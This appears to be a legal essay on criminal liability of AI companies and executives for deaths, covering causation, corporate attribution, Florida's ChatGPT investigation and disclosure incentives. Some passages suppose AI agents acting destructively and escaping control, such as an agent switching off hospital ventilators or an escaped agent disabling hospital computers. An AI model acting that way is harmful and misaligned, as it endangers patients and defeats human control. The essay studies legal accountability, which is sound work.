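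Negligent homicide matters most for executives who dismiss AI risk, because other developers' warnings would help show what a careful executive would have noticed.

California's nearest equivalent to extreme indifference is "implied malice". This was the issue in the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to control them, but she kept walking them through her apartment building without muzzles. The state's supreme court held that implied malice required her to know she was endangering someone's life, and the trial court later reinstated her murder conviction. An AI executive who had read 30 reports of a model nearly killing people and left it running unchanged would be in a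 similar position, much more so than one who had only forecast a catastrophe in an interview.

### Whether the victim would have died anyway

Factual causation normally depends on the "but for" test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Experts said the heroin had contributed to his death but could not say he would have lived without it. The US Supreme Court held that this was not enough for the longer sentence that federal law imposes when a drug sale results in death.

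A chatbot case could fail for the same reason if the killer could have found the information with a search engine. A prosecutor might do better by focusing on particular victims. If the killer chose the time of the attack on a chatbot's advice, the people he shot might not have been there had he attacked an hour later. But the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he would have chosen a different time without that advice.

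The test may be easier to apply to an AI agent that acts by itself. If an agent switched off a hospital's ventilators, the computer logs might show exactly which command did it.

### When a user's crime breaks the chain

Legal causation requires a link between conduct and death that is close enough to justify punishment. Courts have traditionally held that another person's free and deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, so a shop that sells a kitchen knife does not legally cause a stabbing committed with it. Courts are less likely to excuse a defendant who had good reason to expect the crime.

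In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son shot four students dead at Oxford High School. His father had bought him the gun. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed both parents a violent drawing he had made, but they did not take him home. A state appeals court had allowed the case to go to trial because a jury could find that the shooting was reasonably foreseeable.

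AI companies usually know far less about any one user. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI may have known more. In February 2026, an attack in British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter from ChatGPT months earlier, but the user opened another account. The Wall Street Journal reported that staff alarmed by posts about gun violence had considered alerting the police, but that the company decided not to.

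Those reports make the attack look more foreseeable than most misuse of a chatbot, though they do not show that anyone at OpenAI expected it. Treating the decision as a crime is also a problem because, while parents have a legal duty to control their children, a company's failure to report a customer is not homicide unless the law required the company to act.

Suicide is different because the person who acts is also the victim. Section 210.5 of the *Model Penal Code* allows a homicide conviction for causing a suicide only if the defendant purposely caused it by force, duress or deception, so recklessness is not enough. States without that rule can convict a defendant who was only reckless. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter because she had told her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide. A chatbot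 could produce much the same words, but Carter knew what was happening in the truck, while nobody at an AI company normally reads a conversation as it takes place.

### When the system does something unexpected

An AI system is not a person in criminal law, so its behaviour should not break the chain of causation the way a human criminal's decision can. A court would probably treat it more like an animal or a machine and ask whether the company could have foreseen what it did.

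Prosecutors may look first at the person who was supposed to be monitoring the system. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, according to Just Security. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

How exactly a company must foresee the cause of a death is less clear, and the courts in two well-known disasters took different approaches.

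Barnett Welansky ran the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub where a fire killed about 490 people on 28 November 1942. He was ill in hospital that night. A 16-year-old employee lit a match to see a light bulb he was replacing, and a decorative palm tree apparently caught fire. Many guests could not escape because emergency exits were locked or hard to find. A jury convicted Welansky on 19 counts of involuntary manslaughter, and he received 12 to 15 years in prison. In *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), the state's highest court upheld the convictions. It held that prosecutors did not have to prove he caused the fire, because his reckless disregard for his guests' safety in the event of a fire was enough.

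That court also held that a defendant could be guilty without realising how grave the danger was, if an ordinary person would have realised it. The Massachusetts test was therefore easier to meet than the *Model Penal Code*'s.

*People v. Warner-Lambert Co.* (1980) had the opposite outcome. The company made chewing gum at a New York factory, where it used magnesium stearate powder to stop the gum sticking to the machines. In February 1976, its insurer warned that the dust could explode. The company made some changes, but dust was still present that November, when an explosion killed six workers.

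A grand jury indicted Warner-Lambert and several of its managers for manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. New York's highest court dismissed the charges before trial. It accepted that there was evidence the defendants knew about the general risk of an explosion, but found too little evidence that they could have foreseen what triggered this one. Experts had suggested a mechanical spark, or a reaction involving liquid oxygen that formed because the machines were so cold, but the court thought the prosecution had offered only speculation.

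Comparing exactly what each defendant was accused of doing wrong makes the two decisions easier to reconcile. Welansky failed to provide usable exits, which would have been deadly in almost any fire. Warner-Lambert allegedly allowed an explosion hazard, so the court wanted to know how the explosion had started.

A prosecutor would therefore do better to charge an AI developer with leaving out a safeguard, such as a reliable way to shut the system down, that would have saved lives regardless of why the system misbehaved. A charge based only on building a dangerous model would invite the objection that succeeded in New York, because developers often cannot explain why a model acted as it did. Years of public warnings about AI disasters would not overcome that objection, since Warner-Lambert had also received a general warning.

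### The Pinto trial and the limits of internal documents

On 10 August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway. The car caught fire, killing three teenagers, Judy and Lyn Ulrich and their cousin Donna. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide. Prosecutors argued that the company's executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and disregarded the danger to save money.

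The prosecutors had internal Ford documents to support their case, including crash test results. But the judge kept most of the documents from the jury, largely because they concerned earlier versions of the Pinto. Ford's lawyers also argued that the van had been going so fast that other small cars would have leaked fuel too. In March 1980, after four days of deliberation, the jury acquitted the company. A conviction would have brought a fine of at most $30,000.

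The best-known Ford document, an analysis that valued a human life at about $200,000, is less damning than its reputation suggests. It covered fuel leaks in rollovers of American cars and light trucks in general, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto.

AI developers could raise similar objections to an old memo. A test report on one model may be weak evidence about its successor, especially if the company retrained the model or added safeguards. Even if the judge admits every document, jurors may decide that the company knew about the hazard but that something else caused the death.

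### PG&E's guilty pleas

Prosecutors have had more success against a company over a much larger disaster. In June 2020, Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully causing a fire over the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise in November 2018. The fire killed 85 people, but prosecutors left one death, a suicide, out of the manslaughter counts.

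Investigators traced the fire to a worn hook, nearly a century old, that broke and let a live power line fall. That gave them a specific failure to connect with the deaths. Wind and dry vegetation helped the fire spread, but those conditions are why a utility has to maintain its lines.

Involuntary manslaughter in California requires criminal negligence, while the fire charge against PG&E required recklessness. The judge fined the company about $3.5 million, and no employee was charged over the deaths. PG&E pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the evidence was strong enough. Still, the case shows that a corporation can be convicted of killing dozens of people because of an ordinary maintenance failure, even if no executive predicted a catastrophe.

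### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

The only known criminal investigation of a leading AI developer over deaths concerns a much smaller disaster, a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The gunman killed two people and wounded five or six others, depending on the report. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors want the death penalty. His trial was due in October 2026 but will now begin on 8 June 2027, according to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026).

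Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His office says that Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, he also asked how many victims it takes to get media coverage, and that his last question was about his shotgun's safety mechanism. The evidence in his case includes more than 200 AI messages. Uthmeier has since extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, whose alleged killer had also used ChatGPT.

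Uthmeier argues that OpenAI may have been an accomplice to the shooting. His prosecutors told him that they would charge a person with murder for giving the answers ChatGPT gave. The comparison assumes that the person would have understood what Ikner planned. Criminal law does not recognise a mental state in ChatGPT, so prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had the necessary intent. No public report shows that anyone there read the conversation before the shooting.

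OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The company says it gave police information about the account after the shooting and continues to cooperate. The public availability of the information helps OpenAI on factual causation, but an answer can be useful to a killer even if he could have found the same information elsewhere.

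Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media that Uthmeier would have difficulty if he pursued criminal liability. Volokh was also concerned about privacy, because companies that have to guess which users are planning crimes may have to monitor everyone's conversations. This concern applies more strongly to a broad duty to look for suspicious users than to cases where a company's existing systems have already flagged a conversation and an employee has read it.

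Uthmeier initially said he did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable. He wanted to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". By September 2026, his office was still examining how much executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and how involved they were, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Public reports up to late November mentioned no charges.

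CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that legislation Uthmeier proposed in September would make a company liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI product that participated in a crime. This might remove the need to prove that anyone at the company intended the crime. Uthmeier's office had not yet drafted a bill, and lawmakers could not consider one until March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders called a special session.

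### Why aiding a crime normally needs more than recklessness

An accomplice can be convicted of the same crime as the person who commits it, so courts require more than awareness that the help might be misused. Florida's standard jury instruction requires the accomplice to have consciously intended that the crime take place. Without such a rule, a car hire company that knows a few of its customers are bank robbers might be guilty of their robberies.

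Just Security illustrates the difference with two federal prosecutions. Backpage, a classified advertising site, removed explicit language from prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on evading its rules. Several executives pleaded guilty or were convicted by a jury. The charges required intent similar to that required for aiding and abetting. FedEx, by contrast, allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial, after the judge had questioned whether they could prove intent. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, just as OpenAI offers the same chatbot to everyone.

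*Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, a Daily Journal essay by a criminal law professor, compares AI developers with the defendant in *People v. Lauria* (1967), who ran a telephone answering service that he knew some prostitutes used. A California appeals court held that this knowledge did not make him part of a conspiracy with them. The essay concludes that prosecutors cannot prove the intent required of an accomplice against developers who have no stake in their users' crimes, however foreseeable an occasional tragedy may be. The professor dislikes this result and thinks the law should change.

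The *Lauria* court suggested that a supplier who knows for certain that his service is helping someone commit a serious felony might be treated as intending that felony. This could matter if staff at an AI company knew that a particular user was planning a murder and kept serving him, but the knowledge that some unidentified user might plan one is much less specific and certain.

Under section 2.06(4) of the *Model Penal Code*, someone who meant to encourage the conduct that caused a death can be an accomplice to manslaughter even if he was only reckless about the death itself. For example, a passenger who knows about the bad brakes and urges the van driver to take the hill can be an accomplice if a pedestrian dies. This rule does not fit the Florida shooting, since nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to encourage anyone to fire a gun.

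Prosecutors could charge OpenAI over its own negligence or recklessness instead of the gunman's conduct, which would remove the need to prove that the company wanted the shooting to happen. Experts who spoke to the news agency AFP considered this the most plausible basis for a charge, according to The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). They said that such charges are often misdemeanours, but Florida treats manslaughter by culpable negligence as a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thought a conviction would be difficult without internal documents showing that the company had recognised the risks and perhaps not taken them seriously enough. Prosecutors would also have to show that the gunman's decision did not break the chain of causation.

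### Whether a warning of extinction covers a smaller harm

A developer's warnings about extinction would be much weaker evidence in such a case than documents about violent users. Under section 2.03(3) of the *Model Penal Code*, when an offence requires recklessness about a result, that result must generally be within the risk the defendant knew about. A result outside that risk still counts if the only difference is that the expected harm would have been "more serious or more extensive". It can also count if it is the same kind of harm and was not too remote or accidental to have a fair bearing on guilt.

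A prosecutor might argue that an executive who feared human extinction feared a more extensive harm than two deaths at a university. Taken literally, a warning of extinction would then cover every death that AI causes. But the exception applies only if the feared and actual harms differ in scale alone, and they may also come about in completely different ways.

Suppose the driver takes out a petrol tanker with a leaking valve, knowing that it could blow up half the town. If the leak starts a small fire that kills one man, she cannot defend herself by saying she expected something worse. If instead a sound tyre bursts and the tanker runs the man over, what she knew about the valve has very little to do with his death, and a court would probably find the collision too accidental a result of ignoring the leak.

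The table applies the same reasoning to an AI executive.

| Risk the executive acknowledged | Death that follows | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A future superintelligence could cause human extinction | A user shoots two people after asking a chatbot for advice | Poor, because the system and the route to harm are different |
| This chatbot gives useful advice to people planning attacks | A user shoots two people after asking it for advice | Close |
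| This model could help someone start a pandemic | A user makes a pathogen with its help and kills three people | Close, because only the scale is different |
| Escaped AI agents could cause a catastrophe | An escaped agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies | Arguable, depending on how the executive expected the catastrophe to happen |

An executive who had given a general warning about catastrophic risk might find it harder to claim that she had not understood an alarming test report. But prosecutors would still need the report and evidence that she had read it.

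OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 could give advice on crimes fits the facts of the Florida investigation more closely than Altman's remarks about the end of the world. The subpoenaed policies on users who threaten violence may fit even more closely.

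## Companies and executives: whose state of mind counts

Only the people who work for a company can know about a danger, and at a large AI developer the person who understands it may not be the person who approves the release. Courts need a rule for deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's. These rules vary so much between jurisdictions that a developer could be convicted in one and acquitted in another on the same facts.

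A charge against a company is also separate from a charge against its chief executive. The company can be guilty even if no executive is. If convicted, the company faces fines and court supervision, whereas an executive can go to prison.

### Any employee, or only senior ones

Under federal law, a company can be charged with its agents' knowledge and purposes. The rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). In 1904, two of the railroad's traffic managers agreed to refund sugar shippers five cents from a published rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds. Federal law prohibited such rebates, and the company was fined $108,000. It argued that its directors had never authorised a crime and that the fines would punish innocent shareholders. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a company can act only through its agents and profits from what they do.

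Federal courts now apply this principle, called *respondeat superior*, to crimes in general. A company is liable when any employee, however junior, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The 1909 opinion made an exception for crimes that companies by their nature cannot commit but did not list them. PG&E's guilty pleas to manslaughter suggest that unintended killing is no longer one of these crimes, at least in California.

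Some employee must still have committed the crime. Suppose one engineer releases a model without realising it is dangerous, and a colleague who knows about the danger has no say in the release. Neither has acted recklessly, so there is no crime to attribute to their employer.

The *Model Penal Code* has a narrower rule for ordinary offences such as manslaughter. Under section 2.07, a company is guilty only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone whose duties are so important that his conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. The manager who decides when a firm's vans are repaired might qualify, though a van driver would not.

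The general endangerment offences are state crimes, and not all states follow the code. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 20.20*, a New York company can be guilty of a misdemeanour through the conduct of any employee acting within the scope of the job, while most felonies require the involvement of the board or a high managerial agent. A New York prosecutor could therefore convict a developer of the lesser grade of reckless endangerment based on what a mid-level engineer did and knew, but the more serious grade would require the involvement of someone senior. New Jersey's rule, in Justia's *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024), makes a company liable for offences by any employee acting within the scope of the job unless the legislature indicated otherwise. New Jersey's offence of risking widespread injury is therefore easier to use against a company than Pennsylvania's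 similar offence, because Pennsylvania follows the code and requires the involvement of senior people.

### Adding together what employees know

Suppose a mechanic at a delivery firm knows that a van's brakes are failing, and a dispatcher knows that the van's route today includes a steep hill. They have not spoken, and nobody has told the driver about the brakes. Together, the firm's staff know both facts, but none of them knows that a van with failing brakes is about to go down a steep hill.

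The leading American case on combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size and did not. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would convict it of having poor internal communications. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among employees and should not escape liability just because no individual knew everything.

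The jury convicted the bank but acquitted two head tellers of helping it break the law. A company can therefore be guilty when the employees on trial with it are not.

However, the offence also had to be wilful, and the judge did not let jurors infer wilfulness by combining what different employees knew. They had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both, including a former teller's testimony that one of the head tellers had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., emphasised this limit in a civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International, refusing to let jurors infer a company's guilty knowledge from pieces of information that different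 employees had held innocently.

Collective knowledge is even harder to use to prove recklessness, because conscious disregard means going ahead with the risk in mind, and nobody at the delivery firm did that. A prosecutor could argue that the firm was flagrantly indifferent because it had no system for passing on mechanics' warnings, but this sounds more like gross negligence. A court would have to extend the *Bank of New England* reasoning from knowledge of a filing rule to awareness of a danger, and a state court applying the code's wording would probably still look for one senior person who was aware of the danger.

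In OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, as in the van example, different staff saw different warning signs, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about all of them. If a court combined everyone's knowledge, OpenAI would count as having known about every sign before it restarted the tests. Even then, a prosecutor would do better to find one person who had seen several of the signs and could have stopped the tests. The internal records that the state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve may show whether there was such a person.

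### England's senior-manager rule and corporate manslaughter

English courts have refused to combine employees' states of mind. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter, which then required recklessness. The judge stopped the case against the company in 1990. Several people had made serious mistakes, but prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough to represent the company had been reckless.

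The judge was applying the identification doctrine, under which a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will", usually a director, committed the offence. Small firms were the easiest to convict under this doctrine because their owners often make operational decisions themselves.

Parliament relaxed the test in 2023, but only for economic crimes such as fraud. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, headed *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, makes an organisation guilty if a senior manager commits one of the listed offences while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this approach to all offences, as HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains. The new rule took effect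 on 29 June 2026, according to rradar's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 corporate criminal liability*. Decisions about AI models made before then would presumably still fall under the old test.

Whether someone is a senior manager depends on what they do, not on their title. According to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the term is likely to cover anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation is run, or who actually manages it. If a senior manager at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, recklessly created a risk of serious harm to the public, the company could be guilty of statutory public nuisance along with the manager. The new test makes less difference when the suspect is a chief executive, who would probably have counted under the old test too.

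The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, by contrast, does not require prosecutors to prove that anyone was aware of the risk. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the person who died. Senior management's part in the failure must be a substantial element of the breach. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. Jurors may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure.

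The *Guide to the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* notes that the 2023 definition of a senior manager comes from the 2007 Act. The same people therefore matter under both laws. Under the senior-manager rule, one of them must have committed a crime, whereas under the 2007 Act the jury looks at how they ran the organisation. The 2007 Act applies only after a death. Its main penalty is an unlimited fine, and nobody can go to prison under it. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical, was fined £385,000 in 2011 after a pit collapsed and killed a young geologist.

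American law has no close equivalent. Harlow's *Corporate Criminal Liability for Homicide* (2011) describes the American framework as ill fitting and largely ineffective, and proposes a model statute to make companies directly liable for homicide. Australia's federal criminal code goes further in a different way. It lets prosecutors prove a company's fault by showing a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated breaking the relevant law, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Fault elements other than negligence*. If an AI company's managers routinely overruled its testers to meet launch dates, that might be enough even if no one could establish who had made a particular decision.

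### Three speakers

Suppose a developer's chief executive, who approves every release, has published an estimate that AI may cause mass death. A safety researcher at the company has published a similar estimate but has no say over releases. The board has received both estimates and let the releases continue. Suppose also that the latest model has caused a death, that both estimates covered the danger from this model, and that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. The company's guilt then depends mostly on whose awareness counts as the company's.

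| Rule | Chief executive | Researcher | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal *respondeat superior* | Company liable | Not liable on the researcher's awareness alone | Liable if the directors approved the release |
| *Model Penal Code* 2.07 | Company liable | Not liable | Liable if the board authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence |
| Collective knowledge | Adds little | The company may know what the researcher knew, but conscious disregard needs separate proof | Adds little, because the board already has both warnings |
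| UK senior-manager rule, 2026 | Company liable | Not liable | Liable if a director personally committed the offence |
| UK Corporate Manslaughter Act 2007 | The estimate is evidence that the danger was known | The company's handling of the warning is evidence of how well it was run | Doing nothing about the warnings is evidence of a gross breach |

The chief executive is the easiest case under every rule because she both knows of the risk and makes the decision. Her estimate of the risk isn't necessary under the manslaughter Act, though it would make it harder for the company to argue that it had no reason to take more care.

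The researcher's estimate matters mainly if someone with authority reads it. The manslaughter Act is a partial exception, because a company whose safety staff cannot get a warning to senior managers may be badly run, and the warning could then count against it even if no executive saw it. Real jobs are also less clear-cut than the one in this example. If a release needs the head of safety's approval, a court might well treat her as a senior manager.

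The rules differ most in how they treat the board. The code's phrase "recklessly tolerated" fits directors who read both warnings and did nothing, but there must be an offence for them to tolerate. If the executive who approved the release sincerely thought it was safe, it is unclear whether the directors' awareness of the risk could supply the missing mental state. In England, the prosecution would have to identify a director who personally committed an offence, and staying silent in a meeting may not be enough.

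Directors can also disagree. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI director who warned that most people could die, could hardly deny having considered the possibility, but his warning does not show that the other directors agreed. A prosecutor would need minutes, emails or testimony to show what each of them believed.

### When an executive is personally guilty

Executives cannot avoid a criminal charge by saying that they were acting for the company. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who does something in a company's name, or causes someone else to do it, is as responsible as if she had done it in her own name. But a prosecutor must show what the executive did and that she had the required state of mind, not just that she was in charge. A chief executive who left release decisions to a deputy and never saw the test results may have a good defence, even if the deputy's recklessness is enough to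 convict the company.

The code also covers omissions. If the law imposes a duty on a company, an employee with primary responsibility for carrying it out is personally liable for recklessly failing to do so. This could reach an executive who recklessly ignored her company's legal duty to test models.

Steinbuch (2007), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior*, proposed criminal penalties for responsible executives who intentionally or recklessly put dangerously defective products or services on the market. He hoped to make executives bear the consequences of the harm themselves, which a fine on their company does not do.

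One American doctrine lets prosecutors convict executives without proving that they knew of an offence. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and 1972. The company pleaded guilty to breaking federal food law, but Park went to trial, arguing that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. Executives have a defence if they were powerless to prevent the violation.

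This is known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and it can lead to prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty to misdemeanours without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

A prosecutor could not use the responsible corporate officer doctrine to convict an AI executive of manslaughter or reckless endangerment. *Park* interpreted a food safety statute that did not require awareness. The general offences require awareness or at least criminal negligence, and an executive's authority to stop a release does not show that she knew it was dangerous. *Park* still shows how warnings can serve as evidence. Prosecutors were allowed to show that Park had received an earlier letter about filthy conditions at a Philadelphia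 warehouse, because it undermined his claim that he could rely on his subordinates. A legislature could create a similar offence for AI executives, but it would have to do so explicitly.

### Film Recovery, Massey Energy and Boeing

Film Recovery Systems used cyanide to extract silver from old X-ray film at a plant near Chicago. In February 1983, a worker named Stefan Golab collapsed at the plant and died of cyanide poisoning. Prosecutors argued that managers knew the fumes were making people ill and had not told the workers what they were breathing. Many of the workers were immigrants who spoke little English. In 1985, a judge convicted the company's president, Steven O'Neil, and two other managers of murder, and sentenced each to 25 years. He convicted the company of involuntary manslaughter.

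An Illinois appeals court overturned the convictions in 1990 because the trial judge's findings about the defendants' states of mind were inconsistent. The judge had convicted the men of murder, which required knowledge, and of reckless conduct on the same evidence. Unlike the *Model Penal Code*, Illinois law treated knowledge and recklessness as mutually exclusive. The company's conviction had a similar problem because its state of mind came from its managers, who the judge had found acted knowingly. The case ended in 1993, when all three men pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. O'Neil received three years in prison.

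The managers in that case worked closer to the danger than Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy. In April 2010, an explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to violate mine safety standards and with misleading regulators and investors, but not with homicide. In December 2015, a jury convicted him of conspiring to wilfully violate the standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the more serious charges. He received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

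A federal appeals court upheld Blankenship's conviction in 2017 and approved an instruction that let jurors treat reckless disregard as wilfulness. The recklessness was about whether the mine would break safety rules. This was easier to prove than recklessness about an explosion because Blankenship had received daily reports of violations. In 2021, the same court rejected a further challenge based on documents that prosecutors had failed to hand over.

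Boeing was prosecuted for deception after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS and that this deception affected the training airline pilots received. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, in exchange for prosecutors putting the charge on hold.

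The department did not accuse senior management of taking part. Under federal law, the technical pilots' conduct was enough to make Boeing liable, but under the *Model Penal Code* rule a prosecutor would probably have had to show that someone more senior was involved. Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots, was the only individual charged, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Under a new agreement in 2025, Boeing promised to pay or invest about $1.1 billion and did not have to plead guilty. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, and the victims' families took their objections to a federal appeals court.

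Only one of these three cases produced homicide convictions that lasted, and those came from plea deals. Three famous cases cannot show how often prosecutors choose each type of charge, but prosecutors might prefer charges based on a lie or a broken safety rule because they do not have to prove how likely a death was or that a particular decision caused it. An AI developer that hid a failed safety test from a regulator could face a charge like Boeing's, but that charge would not fit a developer that published the result and released the model anyway, even if the release was just as dangerous.

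### Florida's proposal for corporate penalties

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a law aimed at companies instead of executives, although he acknowledged that you "can't lock up a company behind bars". According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), it would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including companies with practical control over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings.

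The proposal could therefore cover several companies at once. If a business bought access to a developer's model, changed its safety settings and offered it to customers as an app, prosecutors might be able to charge both companies. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* indicates that making a system available to users in Florida would count, so the law could reach a developer in California. Uthmeier also suggested that the law could extend to social media companies that use AI, according to Espy.

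The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. A court might also be able to suspend a convicted company's business in Florida, which could matter more to a large developer than a fine.

Uthmeier's office has not specified what a company would have to know or intend. The word "participates" does not settle the question, because a chatbot has no state of mind in criminal law that a court could attribute to its owner, as it can with an employee's. If the eventual law has no mental element, a developer could be guilty because of a conversation that nobody at the company had read, and its executives' warnings would hardly matter. If the law requires recklessness, prosecutors would have to prove that someone whose state of mind counts as the company's was aware of the risk. Legislators would then have to decide whether that person could be any employee or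 only a senior manager.

On the day of Uthmeier's announcement, Mitch Perry of States Newsroom reported that no bill was ready to file. A new criminal law also could not apply to the 2025 shooting that prompted Uthmeier's investigation of OpenAI.

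## Whether fear of prosecution would silence risk disclosure

If an executive's warnings can help convict her, her lawyers have a good reason to ask her to stop giving them. Her silence would not make the technology safer and might make it more dangerous, because regulators and outside researchers learn much of what they know about advanced AI from the companies that build it.

### How silence would spread

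The worry is about a chain of events that starts with a court case and ends with ignorance:

1. A prosecutor uses an executive's published estimate to help prove that she knew about a risk.
2. Lawyers at other companies advise their own executives not to give estimates.
3. Researchers stop putting estimates in memos and messages, in case a court orders the company to hand them over.
4. Managers become reluctant to look for dangers at all, because a bad test result would leave a record.
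5. Regulators and the public learn less about the risk, and so do the people who decide whether to release a model.

The early steps are much more likely than the later ones. An executive loses little by declining to answer an interview question, but a company that stops testing its models loses a lot, because it also needs to know what they can do in order to sell them. The chain could therefore stop at the second or third step.

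How much the silence would matter depends on what people stop saying. Public forecasts are the easiest to give up and usually the weakest evidence in court. Without them, voters and legislators would be less aware that people who know the technology well are worried about it. Internal estimates tend to concern a particular model, so they are more useful both to a prosecutor and to the colleagues who have to choose that model's safeguards.

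The information that does most for safety is often also the best evidence that a developer was aware of a risk. Safety tests matter most, because a company that doesn't run them may release a dangerous model in good faith, whereas a chief executive who keeps a risk estimate to herself still knows of the danger. Incident reports can warn other developers about a fault their own systems share, but they also put the company that wrote them on notice, which would make a second, similar incident much harder to excuse.

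### When silence pays

A simple model shows how a developer that cared only about legal penalties might decide. Suppose it sees a 2% chance that its new model will cause a death that leads to a criminal trial. If nobody has written down an estimate of the risk, the chance of conviction at that trial is 30%. A written estimate raises it to 50%. The developer values the cost of a conviction, including lost business, at $5 billion. The added expected penalty from writing the estimate is:

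2% × (50% − 30%) × $5 billion = $20 million

Suppose also that the law requires developers to disclose such estimates, with a fine of $100 million for concealing one, and that there is a 10% chance of the concealment coming to light. The expected penalty for concealment is:

10% × $100 million = $10 million

Silence is cheaper by $10 million. These numbers are invented, and fairly small changes reverse the result.

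| Change to the example | Added expected penalty from speaking | Expected penalty for concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $10 million | Silence |
| The chance of exposure is 30% | $20 million | $30 million | Speaking |
| No law requires disclosure | $20 million | Nothing | Silence |
| Other records already prove awareness, so the estimate adds only 5 points to the chance of conviction | $5 million | $10 million | Speaking |
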